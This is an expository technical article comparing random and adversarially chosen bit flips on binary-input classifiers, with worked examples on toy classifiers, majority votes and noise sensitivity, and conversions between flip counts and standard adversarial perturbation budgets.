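# Random and chosen bit flips in binary inputs: how flip counts compare with adversarial perturbation budgets

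## What is being counted when the bits of an input are flipped?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers take binary inputs, which are lists of n numbers, each either 0 or 1. The set of all such lists is written {0,1}ⁿ, and each position is one bit. A black-and-white image is a binary input with one bit per pixel. A record of which features something has is also a binary input. For example, a malware detector may receive a 1 for every feature a program has and a 0 for every feature it lacks. Commercial systems that read cheques, licence plates and invoices typically convert a scan to pure black and white before they classify it, as Balkanski, Chase and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Binary Image Recognition Systems*.

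Flipping a bit changes it from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, which is the smallest change possible in a binary input. Someone can shift every pixel in a colour photograph by an amount too slight to see, but a pixel in a binary image can only keep its colour or take the opposite one. The number of flipped bits is therefore a natural measure of how much an input has changed, and the number of flips a classifier withstands is a natural measure of its robustness. A tester can find the second number by flipping bits at random until the classifier's output changes, or by searching for the smallest set of flips that changes it. On the same classifier and input, the two results can differ by a factor of several hundred.

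### Random flips and chosen flips

The Hamming distance between two binary vectors is the number of positions in which they differ. Flipping k different bits of an input therefore produces a vector at Hamming distance k from it.

In *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018) flip the bits of an input one at a time, in random order and without repeats, until the classifier's answer first differs from its original answer. The random-flip count is the average number of flips this takes. If the answer is still the same after all n bits have been flipped, the run counts as n.

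A second random test fixes the amount of noise in advance. Each bit flips independently with flip probability p, and the tester records how often the classifier's answer differs from its answer on the original input. If the original answer was correct and the noise doesn't change the input's true class, this frequency is the error rate at flip probability p. In a binary image of 784 pixels, about eight flip on average at p = 0.01. Mathematicians call the same quantity noise sensitivity and usually draw the original input uniformly from {0,1}ⁿ, which for images produces something like television static. Their conventions for the amount of noise vary, so figures from different papers may need converting before they can be compared. *Noise sensitivity of Boolean functions and percolation* (Garban and Steif, 2011) replaces each bit with a fresh coin toss with probability ε. On average, half of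 those tosses restore the old value, so ε is twice the flip probability.

The two random tests are closely related, but they can disagree. The random-flip count stops the first time the answer changes, but the error rate depends only on the answer after all the noise has been applied. An answer that changes and then changes back therefore doesn't add to the error rate.

The smallest flip count is the fewest flips that someone with complete knowledge of the classifier needs to change its answer on a given input. It equals the Hamming distance to the nearest input with a different answer. Security research usually approaches it through a perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make. Balkanski and colleagues allow at most k flipped pixels and search within that limit for the image on which the classifier has the least confidence in the original label. An adversarial example is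 an input that someone alters on purpose, within a budget, to make a classifier err. Most papers on adversarial examples state the budget using a norm, a formula for the length of a change, which can be converted to a number of flips for binary vectors.

The random measures are averages, so a harmful set of flips affects them only in proportion to how often chance selects it. In contrast, a single harmful set can determine the smallest flip count, however rare that set is. For example, there are about 2.4 trillion ways to choose five pixels out of 784. If exactly one of those sets changes the answer and no smaller set does, the smallest flip count is five, but a tester who tries a million random sets of five pixels has roughly one chance in 2.4 million of finding the harmful one.

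The same arithmetic makes the smallest flip count hard to compute, because there are too many sets to check unless the count is tiny. Attacks therefore take shortcuts. The basic algorithm in Balkanski and colleagues is greedy: it tries each pixel in turn, flips the one that lowers the classifier's confidence most, and repeats until the label changes or the budget runs out. If it succeeds after six flips, the smallest flip count is six or less, but a failure doesn't show that more flips are needed, because a better choice of pixels might have worked. Published attack results on binary inputs are therefore mostly upper limits on the smallest flip count.

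### Three toy classifiers

Images of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits in the MNIST collection, give n = 784. Suppose a classifier returns only the value of the last pixel. De Palma and colleagues mention a network trained to return the final bit as a simple case in which the nearest differently classified input is always one flip away.

Only the last of the 784 pixels matters, so an attacker who knows the rule can change the answer by flipping that pixel, and the smallest flip count is 1 on every input. When the bits flip in random order, the last pixel is equally likely to come at any place from 1st to 784th. The random-flip count is its average place, (n + 1)/2, which is 392.5 for n = 784, or about half the image. About one run in ten changes the answer within the first 78 flips. At flip probability p, the error rate is also p.

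Parity behaves in the opposite way. A parity classifier answers 1 if the number of 1s in the input is odd and 0 if it is even, so any single flip changes its answer. The smallest flip count is again 1, but now the random-flip count is 1 as well. If each of n bits flips independently with probability p, the probability that the answer stays the same minus the probability that it changes is (1 − 2p)ⁿ. Each bit contributes a factor of 1 − 2p, which is its chance of staying the same minus its chance of flipping. The error rate is therefore (1 − (1 − 2p)ⁿ)/2. With 784 bits and p = 0.01, this is almost exactly 50%, no better than guessing.

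For comparison, De Palma and colleagues also consider a classifier chosen uniformly from all possible ones, which is equivalent to tossing a separate coin for the label of every input. Almost certainly, at least one of the n inputs that differ from a given input by one bit has the other label, so the smallest flip count is 1. Flipping random bits one after another gives an input with an independent label at each step, so it takes two flips on average to reach a different label.

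| Classifier of 784 bits | Smallest flip count | Random-flip count | Answer changes at p = 0.001 | Answer changes at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last pixel only | 1 | 392.5 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Coin-toss labels | 1 (almost surely) | 2 | 27% | 50% |
| Parity of all pixels | 1 | 1 | 40% | 50% |

The single-pixel rule, parity and coin-toss labels are all as fragile as a classifier can be against chosen flips, but their results on random tests span nearly the whole range. A bit is pivotal for an input if flipping it alone changes the answer, and the number of pivotal bits is the classifier's sensitivity at that input. An attacker needs only one pivotal bit, while the result of a random test depends on how many there are. Sensitivity is 1 for the single-pixel rule, 784 for parity and about 392 for coin-toss labels.

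Among classifiers that give each of two answers on exactly half of all inputs, none has a lower error rate under random flips than the single-pixel rule, even though one chosen flip defeats that rule on every input. This holds for any p below one half when inputs are drawn uniformly. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012) shows that any such classifier can be written as a weighted sum of parities over sets of bits, with squared weights that add up to 1. Noise multiplies the contribution of a parity over k bits by (1 − 2p)ᵏ. The contributions therefore shrink least when all the weight is on sets of one bit, which leaves a function that copies or inverts a single bit.

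In machine learning, "bit flip" can also mean a change to a network's stored weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, rather than to its input. Chosen flips do more damage than random ones there too. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% with 13 chosen flips among 93 million weight bits, while 100 random flips reduced it by less than one percentage point. Random flips do occasionally cause severe failure, as in 26 of 500 random trials on a small language model in *Rotated Robustness* (2026). Flipping a single bit could reproduce some of those failures.

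### When does a changed answer count as an error?

So far an attack has succeeded when the answer changes. That is only one of the definitions in use. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the literature into three, according to what the classifier's answer on the altered input is compared with:

- Under *prediction change*, the attack succeeds if the answer differs from the classifier's own answer on the original input.
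- Under *corrupted instance*, it succeeds if the answer differs from the true label of the original input.
- Under *error region*, it succeeds if the answer is wrong for the altered input, whatever the original was.

The definitions coincide when the classifier was right about the original input and the alteration is too small to change the true label. Diochnos and colleagues call the second condition "truth proximity". Both conditions usually hold when a cheque has been read correctly and only a few pixels are flipped, so the choice of definition makes no difference there. The smallest flip count measures the distance to the nearest input that gets a different answer, so it follows the prediction-change definition. *Enhancing Robustness of Neural Networks through Fourier Stabilization* (2021), a later work on binary inputs, adopts that definition by name.

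Parity shows how much the definitions can disagree when truth proximity fails. Suppose an input's correct label is its parity, and the classifier computes parity without error. Flipping any one bit changes both the correct label and the classifier's answer, so the classifier is still right. The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions count this as a successful attack on every input. Under the error-region definition, the classifier makes no errors, so its robustness is infinite. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) use this example in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* as a reason to prefer the error-region definition, which they call "exact in the ball".

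The definitions can also differ in the other direction, with prediction change overstating a classifier's robustness. Diochnos and colleagues show this for conjunctions, rules that output 1 only if every feature on a certain list is present. Suppose the true rule requires two features, and a learning algorithm has settled on a rule that requires those two and eighteen others. A random input lacks about ten of the twenty features, and an attacker who wants the classifier to output 1 must add all the missing ones. The average smallest flip count is therefore very close to ten (for a list of k features, it is exactly k/2 + 2⁻ᵏ). But an attacker who only wants the classifier to be wrong can add whichever of the two truly required features are missing, which makes the true label 1. The classifier still outputs 0 unless the other eighteen features are all present, in which case the attacker can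 remove one of them. Three flips are therefore enough on any input. Diochnos and colleagues use the error-region definition for their general results, which limit robustness to a number of flips proportional to √n.

For images, truth proximity is a claim about human perception, and Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested it in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). They altered 100 greyscale handwritten digits from MNIST by copying in parts of a similar-looking digit from another class. For 55 of the 100, at least 70% of human viewers agreed on a new label. The successful alterations changed 25.9 pixels on average, about 3% of the image, and in one case changing 20 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

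An ordinary network agreed with the new human label on 80% of the digits that people had relabelled. A network built to resist changes to a small number of pixels agreed on only 38%, since it often kept giving the old answer after the digit had become a different one. So a large minimum flip count is good only up to a point. If changing the classifier's answer takes 40 flips, but some set of 25 already turns the digit into a different one for a human reader, the classifier is wrong about that altered digit. A measure based on prediction change would count that mistake as robustness.

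## How does a flip count translate into the budgets used in adversarial-examples papers?

Most papers on adversarial examples deal with grey or colour images. Such an image is a list of numbers, usually scaled so that 0 is fully dark and 1 is fully bright. Subtracting the original image from the altered one gives a list of changes, and a norm turns that list into a single length. Four norms are in common use:

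- The ℓ0 norm is the number of values that changed at all.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute sizes of the changes.
- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
- The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest single change.

If bits are written as 0 and 1, flipping one changes it by +1 or −1. Flipping k bits therefore produces changes whose absolute values add up to k, as do their squares. Theoretical papers often write bits as −1 and 1 instead, which doubles the size of each change.

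| Norm | k flips, bits written 0 and 1 | k flips, bits written −1 and 1 | Most flips within a budget ε, bits written 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | k | k | ε |
| ℓ1 | k | 2k | ε |
| ℓ2 | √k | 2√k | ε² |
| ℓ∞ | 1 | 2 | none if ε is below 1, otherwise all n |

The entries in the last column need rounding down to a whole number. An ℓ2 distance of 6 means 36 flips if bits are 0 and 1 but only 9 if they are −1 and 1, so comparing ℓ2 budgets across papers requires knowing which encoding each paper uses. The ℓ∞ norm is the same for one flip as for all 784, so an ℓ∞ budget either rules out every flip or lets the attacker replace the whole image.

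### Standard budgets, converted to flips

The best-known budgets come from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended image classifiers. *RobustBench* allows an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 or an ℓ2 change of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the ℓ∞ limit is 4/255. A change of 1/255 is one step on the 256-level scale that computers normally use to store brightness. These budgets are still the standard. The maintainers even note on the CIFAR-100 leaderboard that three entries used 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.

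RobustBench doesn't rank MNIST classifiers. A common ℓ∞ budget for MNIST is 0.3, which Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) use in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*.

ℓ0 budgets vary more between papers. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) mainly allows 20 changed pixels on CIFAR-10 and also compares networks trained under several other budgets, including an ℓ1 budget of 12. The attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) also uses 20 pixels for defended CIFAR-10 networks, and 20, 50 and 100 on ImageNet. *USAD* (2026), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, covers 10 to 100 pixels and ℓ1 budgets from 10 to 30. For MNIST, *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) uses 24, 50 and 100 changed values.

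| Images | Budget | Where it is used | Flips of a 0/1 input that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞ = 8/255 | Croce and colleagues | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 = 0.5 | Croce and colleagues | 0 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞ = 4/255 | Croce and colleagues | 0 |
| MNIST | ℓ∞ = 0.3 | Jacobsen and colleagues | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ1 = 12 | Zhong and Liu | 12 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ0 = 20 pixels | Zhong and Liu | 20 |
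| ImageNet | ℓ0 = 20, 50 or 100 pixels | *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* | 20, 50 or 100 |
| MNIST | ℓ0 = 24, 50 or 100 values | Cinà and colleagues | 24, 50 or 100 |

None of the ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budgets in the table allows even one flip. A random-flip test that flips 5% of the bits in a 784-bit image changes about 39 bits. That is an ℓ2 distance of about 6.2, more than twelve times the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 budget.

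Robustness to 39 random flips is measured as an average, while robustness to an ℓ2 attack at 0.5 is measured in the worst case. The inputs also differ in size and in the values they can take. A classifier that withstands the flips therefore can't be called twelve times as robust as one that withstands the attack.

Converting through a second norm can mislead too. Shifting all 784 values of an MNIST image by 0.3 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 8.4, farther than 39 flips would, even though each value moves less than a third of the way to a flip. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of 1.7, about as far as three flips, but in ℓ1 distance the same shift equals about 96 flips.

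Measurements confirm that robustness under one budget is a poor predictor of robustness under another. One CIFAR-10 network from the model list that Croce and colleagues distribute keeps 67.7% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, but its accuracy fell to 6.1% when Zhong and Liu attacked it with a budget of 20 changed pixels. Under the same 20-pixel budget, networks trained against ℓ2 changes of 0.5 kept between 4.9% and 14.1%, and those trained against ℓ1 changes of 12 kept about 17%. Training against strong attacks on a small number of pixels worked much better, and one network trained this way kept 61.7%.

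### Changed pixels in grey and colour images

On a binary image, an ℓ0 budget is a flip count. On a grey or colour image, the same budget gives the attacker much more freedom because each changed pixel can take any value. A binary pixel has one alternative value, a grey pixel with 256 levels has 255, and a colour pixel has almost 17 million.

Papers also differ in what they count. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) count a changed colour pixel once, however many of its three colour values change, and Zhong and Liu do the same. Cinà and colleagues count each colour value separately, so twenty changed pixels can count as sixty changes.

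Early ℓ0 attacks already relied on being able to choose the new values of the pixels they changed. Carlini and Wagner's attack starts from a change with a small ℓ2 norm, which may touch every pixel. It then restores the pixels that contribute least and searches again using only the others, which take on larger changes. It was the first published ℓ0 attack that could make an ImageNet classifier output a class the attacker chose.

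*A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance* (Shamir, Safran and colleagues, 2019) gives a theoretical reason why changing so few coordinates can be enough to alter a network's classification. A network that distinguishes m classes computes one score per class. Within a small region the scores depend linearly on the input, so adjusting about m coordinates is typically enough to move all m scores in any desired direction. The attacker takes many small steps towards the scores of an input from the target class, adjusting the same coordinates each time. Those coordinates may change a lot, but the ℓ0 norm of the perturbation stays at about m. In a ten-class MNIST network, changing the same 11 pixels in different ways was enough to get an image classified as any of the other digits.

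This result doesn't apply to bit flips, even though the paper's title mentions "Hamming distance". Shamir and colleagues assume inputs that can take any real value, even outside the range of valid pixels. A bit has only one other value, so an attacker can't keep adjusting the same eleven bits until the network produces the desired scores.

More recent attacks keep values within the valid range and still need few changes. For the σ-zero attack, Cinà and colleagues report medians of 9 and 16 changed values on two defended MNIST networks, 11 to 32 on four CIFAR-10 networks, and 3 to 23 on four ImageNet networks. These counts depend heavily on the attack. On the MNIST network where σ-zero had a median of 9, the other attacks designed or adapted for the ℓ0 norm had medians between 18 and 89, and one designed for the ℓ1 norm had a median of 463.

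The ℓ0 count from an attack that can use grey values doesn't generally bound the smallest flip count of a binary input from either side. Suppose a classifier accepts grey values but the input is purely black and white. Flips are then a special case of the allowed changes, so the true minimum ℓ0 count can't exceed the smallest flip count. But an attack gives only an upper limit on that minimum, and that limit may be above or below the smallest flip count. If a successful attack uses only the values 0 and 1, its changes are all flips, and their number is an upper limit on the smallest flip count.

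The attack in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* comes close to this case. It sets each newly chosen pixel to fully on or fully off in every colour channel. On a black-and-white image, this would either flip the pixel or leave it unchanged. An undefended CIFAR-10 network classified only 6.0% of test images correctly after the attack changed five pixels, and 0.1% after it changed ten.

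Changes this large are difficult for attacks that follow the gradient, because the gradient gives the direction that changes the classifier's score fastest only for tiny changes to the input. On nine defended CIFAR-10 networks, the effects of changing a pixel, as predicted from the gradient, had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.28 with the actual effects. The new attack therefore uses the gradient to choose candidate pixels, but keeps a change only if it shrinks the classifier's margin.

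A simple model in the same paper shows how much this last rule matters. In the model, 50 of an image's 1,024 pixels are helpful to the attacker, who may change 20 pixels and succeeds if at least 10 of them are helpful. A fresh random choice of 20 succeeds at most about once in 70 million tries. An attacker who swaps one random pixel at a time, and keeps only the swaps that help, needs about 300 steps. Neither method uses a gradient. Most of the difference between random and chosen changes in this model comes from keeping the swaps that help.

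Real networks are more complicated than this model, but keeping only the changes that improve an attack matters for them too. On one CIFAR-10 network trained against sparse changes, the gradient attacks of Zhong and Liu left accuracy above 75%, while a random search that kept its improvements reduced it to 36.2%.

### Pixels stored as eight bits

A tester can also flip bits in a grey or colour image, since ordinary image files are strings of bits. A brightness value stored with eight bits is a whole number from 0 to 255. Flipping bit j, numbered from 0 to 7, changes that number by 2ʲ, or by 2ʲ/255 once the value is scaled to between 0 and 1. Flipping the lowest bit changes the scaled value by 1/255, which nobody can see. Flipping the top bit changes it by 128/255, which is about half the full range and sixteen times the standard CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. Flipping any one of the four lowest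 bits stays within that budget.

The number of flipped bits is therefore a poor guide to the size of the change. A small change can also flip many bits. For example, increasing a pixel from 127 to 128 is the smallest possible change in brightness, but it flips all eight bits, from 01111111 to 10000000.

Random noise makes the differences between bits easy to see. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and hence 24,576 bits. At flip probability p = 0.01, about 246 bits flip. Ignoring a small correction for flips that fall in the same value, the expected squared ℓ2 change is

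3,072 × 0.01 × (1² + 2² + 4² + … + 128²) / 255² ≈ 10.3.

The typical ℓ2 change is the square root of this, about 3.2. Top bits account for three quarters of the squared change, because flipping one contributes 128², or 16,384, and the sum for all eight bits is 21,845. About 31 top bits flip in a typical noisy image, so the image is far outside any ℓ∞ budget in the table of standard budgets. The four lowest bits of each value account for half of the flips but only 0.4% of the squared change. If the noise affected only those bits, about 123 would flip and the ℓ2 change would be 0.2, within the standard budget of 0.5. If 123 top bits flipped instead, the ℓ2 change would be 5.6.

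An attacker doesn't need the top bits, though. Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet classifier give wrong answers by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. This may take very many flips, but no value changes by more than 1/255.

More bits per pixel can also make a classifier easier to attack in ℓ2 norm. Consider a classifier of 28 by 28 images that compares total brightness with a threshold, and an image that falls 14 units short. If the image is binary, each flip changes the total by one full unit, so the attacker has to flip 14 dark pixels, an ℓ2 change of 3.7. If it's grey and no pixel is near full brightness, the attacker can brighten all 784 pixels by less than 5/255 each. The total brightness rises by the same amount, but the ℓ2 change is only about 0.5, because the norm squares each pixel's change and so gives small changes little weight.

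In *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, Dai and Gifford (2021) prove limits on robustness for any class that contains at most half of all possible images. For binary images of 28 by 28 pixels, their formula implies that fewer than 1% of the images in such a class can withstand every set of 47 flips, an ℓ2 distance of about 6.9. With 256 grey levels, the corresponding limit falls to an ℓ2 distance of about 3.5. As the number of levels increases further, the ℓ2 limit approaches a constant that doesn't depend on the number of pixels. Their limits in ℓ0 and ℓ1 norm don't depend on the number of levels.

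The proof for ℓ2 uses images whose pixels can take any value between 0 and 1, almost all of which lie within a fixed ℓ2 distance of another class. Moving from a stored image to one of these and back requires rounding, which adds less ℓ2 distance as the pixel levels get closer together.

Almost all possible images look like television static, so the theorem doesn't give the robustness of a classifier on photographs or digits. It is general enough that its limits also apply to human labels, as Dai and Gifford discuss, provided people leave at least half of all possible images unlabelled. Some small changes must therefore affect what people see. In a line drawing, for example, a thin stroke across a blank page of 28 by 28 pixels takes only about 28 flips.

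### Thresholding and the true label

If coarser pixels make small changes harder, a defender might reduce the number of levels on purpose. The most extreme version is thresholding, which turns every pixel value below 0.5 into 0 and every other value into 1 before the image reaches the classifier. MNIST images lose little from this because most of their pixels are already close to black or white.

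Thresholding removes any change that doesn't move a pixel across 0.5. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 can therefore flip only pixels whose original values were between about 0.2 and 0.8, such as those at the soft edges of a pen stroke. If the original image was purely black and white, the attacker can't flip any. Thresholding doesn't give this protection against an ℓ0 attack, which can move any pixel it selects across the threshold.

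Some of the apparent benefit can also come from weak testing. A tiny change to the input usually has no effect after thresholding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives gradient-based attacks no direction to follow. Croce and colleagues exclude classifiers with zero gradients from their ranking for this reason, and give input rounding as an example. Balkanski and colleagues describe the same obstacle for attacks on binary images, where rounding erases small steps, and steps large enough to survive it tend to flip too many pixels.

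Thresholding also removes changes that matter, which is the more serious problem. Suppose someone adds medium-grey strokes to a 1 until it looks like a 4. If the strokes are slightly darker than the threshold on MNIST's black background, thresholding deletes them and the classifier still classifies the image as a 1. Jacobsen and colleagues show pairs of digits that people read differently but that become identical after thresholding. They call such an input an invariance-based adversarial example, meaning that its true label has changed but the classifier's answer hasn't.

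A change within a standard budget can alter which digit people see. Jacobsen and colleagues altered 100 MNIST digits by at most 0.3 per pixel, blending each with a digit from another class. Human viewers gave 21 of them a new label, though only 14 reached 70% agreement on it. Five of six classifiers kept the old label for all 21, and the sixth got one right. A classifier that never changes its answer within the 0.3 budget must therefore be wrong about some of these images. The experiment doesn't show that defences caused the mistakes, because an undefended network did no better than the defended ones.

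The ℓ2 norm has the same weakness on photographs. In an ImageNet example from the same paper, an almost invisible change to a picture labeled as a tennis ball has an ℓ2 norm of 24.3, while a change with a norm of 23.2 removes the ball and leaves a strawberry. Any ℓ2 budget large enough to allow the first change also allows the second.

A budget is therefore a sensible test of robustness only if none of the changes it allows alter the true label. Croce and colleagues rely on limits that researchers chose with this condition in mind, and 8/255 on a colour photograph is small enough that it plausibly meets it. The larger ℓ0 budgets for MNIST don't. When Jacobsen and colleagues tried to turn digits into other digits by changing as few pixels as possible, they changed about 26 on average, and about half of their attempts succeeded. An attacker who can change 50 or 100 pixels can therefore often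 draw a new digit, in which case the classifier's new label may well be correct.

Whether the label stays correct also depends on which pixels change. Thirty-nine random flips scatter specks over a 784-pixel digit and usually leave it readable, but an attacker can concentrate the same number of flips in one stroke and turn it into another digit. A flip count that suits random noise can therefore be too large for a test against chosen flips.

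## Why does a simple voting classifier withstand many random flips but few chosen ones?

In a majority vote, each bit is a vote for one of two answers, and the answer with more votes wins. A linear classifier works the same way, except that it weights each bit, so some votes count more than others.

Each of the n input bits is −1 or 1, and the score S is their sum. The classifier answers 1 if S ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. On a uniformly random input, the bits are like n fair coin tosses, so S has mean zero and standard deviation √n. Its average distance from zero is close to √(2n/π), or about 0.8√n, so most votes cancel and a small surplus decides the answer.

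Flipping one bit changes the score by 2. An attacker flips only bits that agree with the current answer, so every flip brings the score closer to zero, and about 0.4√n flips are enough, or about 11 for 784 pixels. Balkanski and colleagues prove that the average number of flips needed for nearly the same classifier is at least √n/8, which guarantees only 3.5 here. Both figures grow with √n, but the constant in their proof is looser.

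The smallest number of flips that changes a vote's outcome is also easy to compute exactly, which is unusual. The attacker flips the bits that agree with the current answer, heaviest first, until the answer changes. No smaller set of flips can change it.

### Twelve chosen flips or 248 random ones

In a 784-pixel image with a score of 22, which is about the average distance from zero, 403 pixels agree with the answer and 381 disagree. Flipping eleven agreeing pixels brings the score to zero, which still gives the answer 1, so the smallest flip count that changes the answer is 12.

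A random flip lowers the score by 2 if it hits an agreeing pixel, which happens 51.4% of the time, and raises it by 2 otherwise. These effects nearly cancel, so the average random flip lowers the score by only 0.056. A chosen flip lowers it by 2, about 36 times as much.

Suppose a tester flips k different pixels at random. On average, k(1/2 + S/2n) of them are agreeing pixels, which gives an average score after the flips of

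S(1 − 2k/n).

The actual score varies around this average, because the flips may hit more or fewer agreeing pixels than expected. Each flip is a step of 2 in a nearly random direction, so k independent steps would give a standard deviation of 2√k. Flipping without repeats reduces this to about

2√(k(1 − k/n)),

which falls to zero at k = n, when every pixel has flipped and the score is certain to be −S.

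| Random flips (of 784 pixels) | Average score afterwards | Standard deviation | Chance that the answer differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 21.3 | 6.9 | 0.03% |
| 39 | 19.8 | 12.2 | 4% |
| 78 | 17.6 | 16.8 | 15% |
| 196 | 11.0 | 24.2 | 33% |
| 392 | 0 | 28.0 | 50% |

Twelve random flips change the answer only if all twelve hit agreeing pixels. The chance of that is 403/784 × 402/783 × … × 392/773, or about 0.03%. A normal curve with the table's average and standard deviation gives 0.1%, which is too high because the curve is inaccurate so far from its centre. The normal curve is accurate for the larger flip counts.

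When random flips do change the answer, it is mostly because of chance variation in the score. After 78 flips, the average score is still 17.6, but the standard deviation is nearly as large, so about one run in seven ends below zero.

The percentages in the table describe the answer after exactly k flips. The random-flip count stops at the first change, so it needs a different calculation. Let the lead be the number of agreeing pixels flipped so far minus the number of disagreeing ones. The answer first changes when the lead reaches m, the smallest flip count. By a standard result on random walks, the hitting-time theorem, the average wait for this is m times the average number of steps at which the lead equals m. For large n, this gives

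random-flip count ≈ m × √n × R(S/√n),

where R(z) is the area under the normal curve beyond z, divided by the height of the curve at z. In the example, m is 12, √n is 28 and R(0.79) is about 0.74, so the random-flip count is about 248. That is nearly a third of the image and 21 times the smallest flip count.

Averaged over all inputs, the random-flip count of a large majority vote is about n/4, while the smallest flip count is about 0.4√n. The ratio of these averages grows in proportion to √n and is more than 600 for an image with a million pixels.

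### Lopsided votes and heavy weights

The ratio of the random-flip count to the smallest flip count is largest for close votes. According to the formula, it equals √n × R(S/√n). For scores near zero, R is about 1.25, so the ratio for 784 pixels is about 35. As the score grows, R(z) approaches 1/z and the ratio approaches n/S.

If the score is a fixed fraction c of n, the attacker needs about cn/2 flips. Random flips change the answer once they bring the average score to about zero, which takes n/2 flips. Both counts grow in proportion to n, so their ratio stays at 1/c for any image size. For example, an image with 588 pixels of one colour and 196 of the other has a score of 392. Changing its answer takes 197 chosen flips or about 392 random ones, a ratio of only about 2.

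Balkanski and colleagues construct a multiclass linear classifier that has such inputs. Each class has a template, a random pattern of −1s and 1s, and the classifier chooses the class whose template matches the image in the most pixels. Random templates differ from one another in about half their pixels, so an image identical to its own template has a large margin over every other class. With 784 pixels and ten classes, their formula guarantees that some image in each class withstands any 165 flips. Random flips change the answer on such an image after just under half the pixels have flipped, which is again little more than twice as many.

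These are the most robust images in each class, and a typical random image has a much smaller margin. The smallest number of flips that changes a classifier's output can therefore be proportional to n for its most robust images, even when the average over all inputs is proportional to √n.

A heavily weighted pixel can let a single chosen flip change the answer. Suppose one pixel in a vote over 784 pixels has a weight of 28 and the others each have a weight of 1. The sum of the other 783 votes lies between −28 and 28 on about 68% of random inputs. Flipping the heavy pixel alone changes the answer on all of those inputs, so their smallest flip count is 1.

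In a random-noise test, however, this classifier would appear more robust than the equal vote. At flip probability p = 0.01, its answer changes about 4.5% of the time, compared with about 6.4% for equal weights. The heavy pixel rarely flips, and when it doesn't, it keeps many inputs away from a tie. If its weight rises above 783, the classifier becomes the single-pixel rule, and at the same p its answer changes only 1% of the time.

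### Noise sensitivity of majority and weighted votes

Noise sensitivity, the chance that independent flips with probability p change the answer on a uniformly random input, has a simple limit for majority votes. As n grows, it approaches

arccos(1 − 2p)/π.

Peres gives a short derivation in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority*. For large n, the scores before and after the noise both follow a normal curve, with correlation 1 − 2p. They behave like the horizontal coordinate of a random point in the plane before and after a rotation by an angle α, where cos α = 1 − 2p. Since the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre, the rotation changes the sign of its horizontal coordinate with probability α/π.

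The limiting noise sensitivity is 6.4% at p = 0.01, 20% at p = 0.1 and exactly one third at p = 0.25. At p = 0.1, about 78 of 784 pixels flip. The 20% is higher than the 15% in the table for a score of 22 because noise sensitivity is an average over all scores, and inputs close to a tie raise it.

For small p, the limit is about 0.64√p, so reducing the noise to a quarter only halves the error rate. Noise that flips pn bits typically moves the score by about 2√(pn), and the noise can change the answer only if the score was already that close to zero. Scores spread over a range proportional to √n, so the fraction of inputs that close to zero is proportional to √p.

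Pivotal bits are likewise concentrated in inputs near a tie. In a majority vote over an odd number of bits, a bit is pivotal only if the other votes split evenly. With 785 bits, about 94% of inputs have no pivotal bits, while each of the remaining 6% has 393, so the average sensitivity is about 22. For n bits, it is close to 0.8√n, and O'Donnell shows that no classifier has a higher average if changing a bit from −1 to 1 never changes its answer from 1 to −1.

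Weighted votes can't be much more sensitive to noise than this. Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm proved in *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation* that noise changes the answer of any weighted vote with probability at most a constant times p^¼, and asked what the best exponent was. Peres showed that it is ½, with the probability at most 2√p for any number of bits, any weights and any threshold.

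A textbook by O'Donnell (2021) presents a version of the proof that takes only a few steps:

1. Let p = 1/m for a whole number m. Assign each bit at random to one of m groups, then pick a group at random and flip every bit in it. Each bit flips independently with probability 1/m, so this is the same as ordinary noise.
2. For a fixed input and grouping, flipping a group reverses its total contribution to the score. The classifier therefore acts as a weighted vote with m voters, one for each group.
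3. A weighted vote with m voters has an average sensitivity of at most √m.
4. The chance that flipping one randomly picked group changes the answer is therefore at most √m/m, which is √p.

At p = 0.01, no weighted vote changes its answer on more than 10% of random inputs. This includes votes that a single chosen flip can change on every input. Since every weighted vote has a low error rate under random flips, that rate is weak evidence of how well a vote resists an attacker.

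Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm also conjectured that equal weights make a vote more sensitive to noise than any other weights do. Biswas and Sarkar (2022), in *On The "Majority is Least Stable" Conjecture*, show that this is false for every odd number of bits from five upwards. Their counterexample halves the weight of three of the bits. The differences in error rate are tiny, less than a tenth of a percentage point with five bits and p = 0.45. O'Donnell suggests conjecturing instead that no weighted vote has a noise sensitivity above arccos(1 − 2p)/π.

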